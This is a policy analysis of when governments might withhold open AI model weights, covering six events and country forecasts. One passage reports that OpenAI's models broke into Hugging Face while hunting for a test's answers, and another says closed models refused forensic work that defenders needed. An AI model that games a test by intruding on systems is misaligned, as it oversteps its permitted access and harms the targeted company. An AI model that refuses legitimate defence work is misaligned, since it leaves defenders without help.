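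An event justifies withholding weights only if the world would be safer without the release. Five questions help to judge that.

1. Does the event reveal an ability that free models lack? If people can already download a model with the same ability, stopping another release protects nobody.
2. Can investigators trace the harm to a model from that state? Someone who runs weights offline leaves no record with the developer, so officials may never learn which model an attacker used.
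3. Does the state itself bear the harm? A government will probably react more strongly to an attack on its own hospitals than to one abroad, unless foreigners blame it for the model.
4. Would a remedy short of withholding the weights do? Software companies can fix the flaws an attacker would use, and developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data.
5. Would withholding work if others publish? An ability may be missing from free models today and still be impossible to contain, because a foreign company is about to release it.

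The case for withholding is strongest when the answer to every question except the fourth is yes. Officials may ignore some questions in the days after an attack, but a restriction that fails several is hard to defend for long. The June order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models arguably failed the first question and lasted only 18 days.

### What governments did after six events

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for intelligence work. NTIA had warned that rival states could use open models in military planning, even as it advised against restricting open weights. Investigators could trace this use to an American model, and Meta's licence had forbidden military use without preventing it. But the model was more than a year old, and Chinese companies were already publishing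 better ones. Within days Meta offered Llama to American defence agencies, and two months later the Biden administration still exempted published weights from its licence rule.

Claude Mythos Preview had a new ability to find software flaws. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic kept the weights private and gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. The US government responded with an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing of such models.

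The R Street Institute doubts that limiting access contained the ability. It reports that within weeks two security firms got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models in parallel. But by then the firms could have known that the software had flaws worth looking for, which makes a search much easier. Their success therefore doesn't show that open models would have found the flaws first.

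Withholding weights would have made the most difference in the case of Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders.

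K3 therefore gave people who rely on free models something they had lacked. Beijing, which has authority over the companies that make most of the capable open models, could have delayed that by months, but it let Moonshot publish the weights four days after the evaluation appeared. No one had traced any harm to K3, and much of any future harm would fall on other countries. Washington considered acting against the Chinese developers but had not put them on the Entity List by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

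The Hugging Face intrusion that same month showed how hard it can be to trace an attack. When the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an open one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in while looking for the answers to a test. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people could easily have suspected a Chinese open model.

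Instead the incident became an argument for open weights, because an open model did the forensic work that closed ones had refused. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have denied an American company this defence. Developers of closed models can partly solve the problem by blocking fewer requests from verified defenders, and in October Anthropic expanded a programme that does this.

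Closed models helped researchers find the October flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from an OpenAI model, and that a Google team later found both flaws independently. Before the fixes were ready, European and British cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October.

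Attackers soon used the flaws. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, attributes one break-in to hackers linked to China. The American cyber agency CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to act. But the extent of the successful attacks was unclear, DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction.

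Governments responded to the PHP attacks by ordering repairs and did not restrict AI models. That made sense, because nobody had connected the attacks to an open model and the repairs worked whatever tools the attackers had. Calif also said that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

Repairs are slower in cryptography, which protects banking and state secrets. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing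 that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

This dispute is about findings and closed models, but an open model that could repeat the work would put great pressure on a government to act, because replacing the world's encryption takes longer than installing an update on a website.

The table applies the five questions to all six events. For closed models, the last column shows whether keeping the weights private would contain the ability.

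| Event | State | New to free models? | Traced to its model? | Harm at home? | Milder remedy? | Would withholding work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of Llama | US | No | Yes | Possible | No | No |
| Mythos's abilities | US | Yes | No harm yet | Possible | Partly | For months |
| Kimi K3 evaluation | China | Yes | No harm yet | Possible | Partly | For months |
| Hugging Face intrusion | US | Probably | Yes, closed models | Yes | Yes | For months |
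| PHP flaws | US | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Cryptography findings | US | Probably | No harm yet | Possible | For now | Doubtful |

No government has yet faced serious harm at home that investigators traced to an open model from its own country and that milder measures could not stop. Governments' calm so far is therefore a poor guide to how they would react to such harm.

### How much warning governments get

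New abilities have usually appeared first in closed models, which gives governments some time before anyone can download a model that has them. If open models trail by three to seven months, an ability announced on 7 April 2026 should appear in an open model between 7 July and 7 November.

Mythos Preview allows a rough check of the seven-month figure. Kimi K3 came out within seven months of Preview's announcement but was well short of the best American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, Preview's successor. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Preview, people could download a model with roughly Preview's ability within 211 days of the announcement, just under seven months. The networks test only part of what made Preview alarming, and AISI had cautioned in July that its estimates might not hold for jumps as large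 as this one.

| Days after 7 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 56 | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing |
| About 60 | The EU gets access to Mythos |
| 66 | Washington restricts two Anthropic models |
| 86 | The American testing process starts |
| 91 | Three months have passed |
| 111 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights |
| 192 | China starts registration and proposes licences |
| 211 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
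| 214 | Seven months have passed |
| 216 | Macron hosts the meeting behind the Paris Call |

Washington had a testing process running before the three months were up, but later exempted open models from it. China's registration rule took effect 19 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out and did not noticeably delay them. With a lag of only three months, the Chinese rule would have come too late. Legislation is slower still, and Congress has passed none of its main AI safety bills.

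The European Union used up much of its warning time getting access to Mythos. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that the EU obtained the model about two months after American organisations did. If the warning time had been three months, European defenders would have had about one month left to use Mythos to find and repair flaws.

A government that waits to test the open model has even less time. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights, and the British and American evaluation took seven of those days. Officials who want the option of stopping a release therefore have to base their decision on what closed models can do, months before they see the open one. The US government can ask American companies for access to those closed models, whereas the Chinese government depends more on what Americans publish.

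### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster considers four reasons why the Chinese government might stop open releases, based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. He thinks the first, political dissent, is unlikely to lead to a stop. Dissidents could in theory use an open model to get around state controls, but they would still have to reach people through platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and Chinese developers train some political discipline into the weights.

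Webster takes cyberattacks more seriously. A Chinese model that criminals used in a disaster abroad could damage China's reputation, and he recalls the recriminations over Covid. But Chinese systems were already vulnerable to skilled foreign states, so a better model changes the threat less than one might expect. An attacker also needs expertise, computing power and a motive, and Webster expects Beijing to react more to that combination than to a high score on a hacking test.

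Events since he wrote in August support him. He asked whether officials would accept an open release as capable as Mythos, and in November they let Moonshot publish a model that came close in AISI's tests. Moonshot had removed hacking data first, which may have reassured the officials. Still, this level of ability did not by itself end open releases.

Webster's third possibility is a biological or chemical weapon. A laboratory demonstration might be enough to alarm China's leaders. They could ban the release of the most advanced models, but they could also require developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Webster thinks they might consider those measures sufficient, whether or not foreign experts agreed.

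The fourth hypothesis explains Beijing's patience. Chinese experts told Webster that an extraordinary AI accident would probably happen first to the Americans, who have the stronger models. Chinese officials could then block a coming release or require a specific fix. Webster assumed a gap of about six months, and K3.1 Pro came out nearly five months after Mythos 5, the closed model it roughly matched at hacking. If Chinese companies get closer still, their government will have less time to learn from American accidents. It might then tighten its rules near the frontier out of caution rather than to protect a lead, and observers could easily mistake this for the drift that the claim predicts.

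Huang Li proposes that, without waiting for an accident, the government create a negative list of models that developers may not publish because they could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Cheung and Wang describe this research, which a major state fund supported.

The weapons part of the list would probably cover few models if officials set a high standard of proof. The part on software vulnerabilities could cover almost every good programming model, since finding flaws is a normal part of writing software. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that had alarmed Washington in June, so a strict reading would have barred it and every stronger Chinese model since. The October draft is much narrower on this point and prohibits exports of AI technology that generates malicious code.

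Webster wonders whether it is a mistake to search for a trigger. American scholars spent decades asking why China had not become democratic as it grew richer, and one of his professors compared this to waiting for Godot, who never arrives in Samuel Beckett's play. The question of when Beijing will crack down may likewise reflect the expectations of the people asking it.

Webster is right that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. But his comparison with democracy is weak, because democracy would end the Communist Party's monopoly on power, while control over an industry would not. Beijing let online finance and private tutoring grow for years before it sharply restricted them in 2020 and 2021. Two months after Webster's article, the ministries introduced registration and proposed licences, which CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw as a potential shift away from China's long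 embrace of open weights. Companies kept publishing weights afterwards. Both Webster and the forecasters were partly right, and only forecasts of particular acts, such as the refusal of a licence, can settle their disagreement.

### What would push a government toward openness

A government has the clearest reason to want open models when a foreign supplier cuts off its access. After the June order, European politicians who disagree on most other issues called for more independence. Shamir names Jordan Bardella of the French far right, Geert Wilders in the Netherlands and Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, who compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

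Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, published a note on it, *Dependence Day?* (2026). The council called the shutdown a real case of the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared, and gave two earlier examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under sanctions. The council defended open models against growing distrust. It wanted public buyers to prefer European suppliers and part of Europe's public computing power to go to European frontier research.

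Macron first tried to regain access to the American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that on 17 June he led talks among G7 leaders and technology executives about getting access to the best models through "trusted partners". A national model that may arrive next year is of little use to a government that needs the strongest model for cyberdefence now.

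Europeans also disagreed about how much the order mattered. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued that it may have reflected a legitimate security concern and was not a deliberate kill switch against allies. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without such risky models. Shamir expected little economic harm because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available, and he correctly predicted that access would return. The motive helps predict how often Washington will do this again, but it makes no difference to a hospital that loses its software.

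Losing access to a foreign model makes governments want weights they can keep, even if another country trained them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* indexes government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open model and four did both, so 23 relied at least partly on weights already published. A government that relies on such weights may defend other countries' open releases without paying for any itself.

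Those weights often come from China, and CFG warns Europeans that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the risk is that Beijing could withhold the next release. American pressure can also interfere with adoption. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day.

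Chinese restrictions could make Washington more supportive of open weights. If Beijing refused a licence for the next Kimi model, countries that build on Chinese models would need another source, and the R Street Institute argues that an American open ecosystem might be the only one that neither government controlled. A new Chinese success could have a similar effect. DeepSeek's breakthrough came before the American plan to promote open models, and Kimi K3 came before the industry's campaign to defend them. But Chinese successes also lead to calls for bans, so they move American policy towards supporting domestic open models and restricting foreign ones.

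A long period without serious harm would also matter. Anyone has been able to download K3.1 Pro since early November. If a year passes and investigators find no major attack that depended on it, officials who want licences will have a weaker case, and Beijing might drop the size test from its draft.

### Forecasts for the four countries

A forecast about China should cover only the most capable models, since nothing in the draft suggests that officials want to stop small ones. In the United States, the most likely trigger is an American company releasing an open model that is better at hacking than any already freely available. That would remove much of the reason for exempting open models from the review that closed models face, and officials have already told companies that they may extend the review to open models. The change of control in Congress in January could bring a law sooner,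 even without such a release.

France and the Emirates depend on foreign suppliers, so other governments' decisions are more likely to change their positions than accidents with their own models are. France has already shown how it responds to a cut-off. The Emirates will learn by April 2027 whether Washington renews G42's approval to buy chips.

The forecasts run to the end of 2027 and are judgements based on thin evidence. The last column matters most because it lists the observations that should change a reader's mind.

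| Country | Likeliest trigger | Likeliest response | What would show the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A serious attack on Chinese systems, or an embarrassing one abroad, that investigators trace to a Chinese open model | Officials delay or refuse permission for the strongest new models and leave smaller ones alone | Companies publish their best models within weeks of such an attack, or officials refuse a release without any incident |
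| United States | An American open model that is clearly better at hacking than any free model | The government extends its 30-day review to the strongest open models before release | The government leaves such a model out of the review, or restricts American open models weaker than free Chinese ones |
| France | Another American cut-off, especially one lasting months | Paris seeks access through trusted partners and buys more from Mistral | Paris relies on American promises alone, or presses the EU to restrict open weights |
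| United Arab Emirates | New American conditions when G42's approval comes up for renewal | Abu Dhabi accepts limits on Chinese models and keeps publishing its own | MBZUAI withholds its next flagship's weights after a renewal, or Washington renews without asking for limits on Chinese models |
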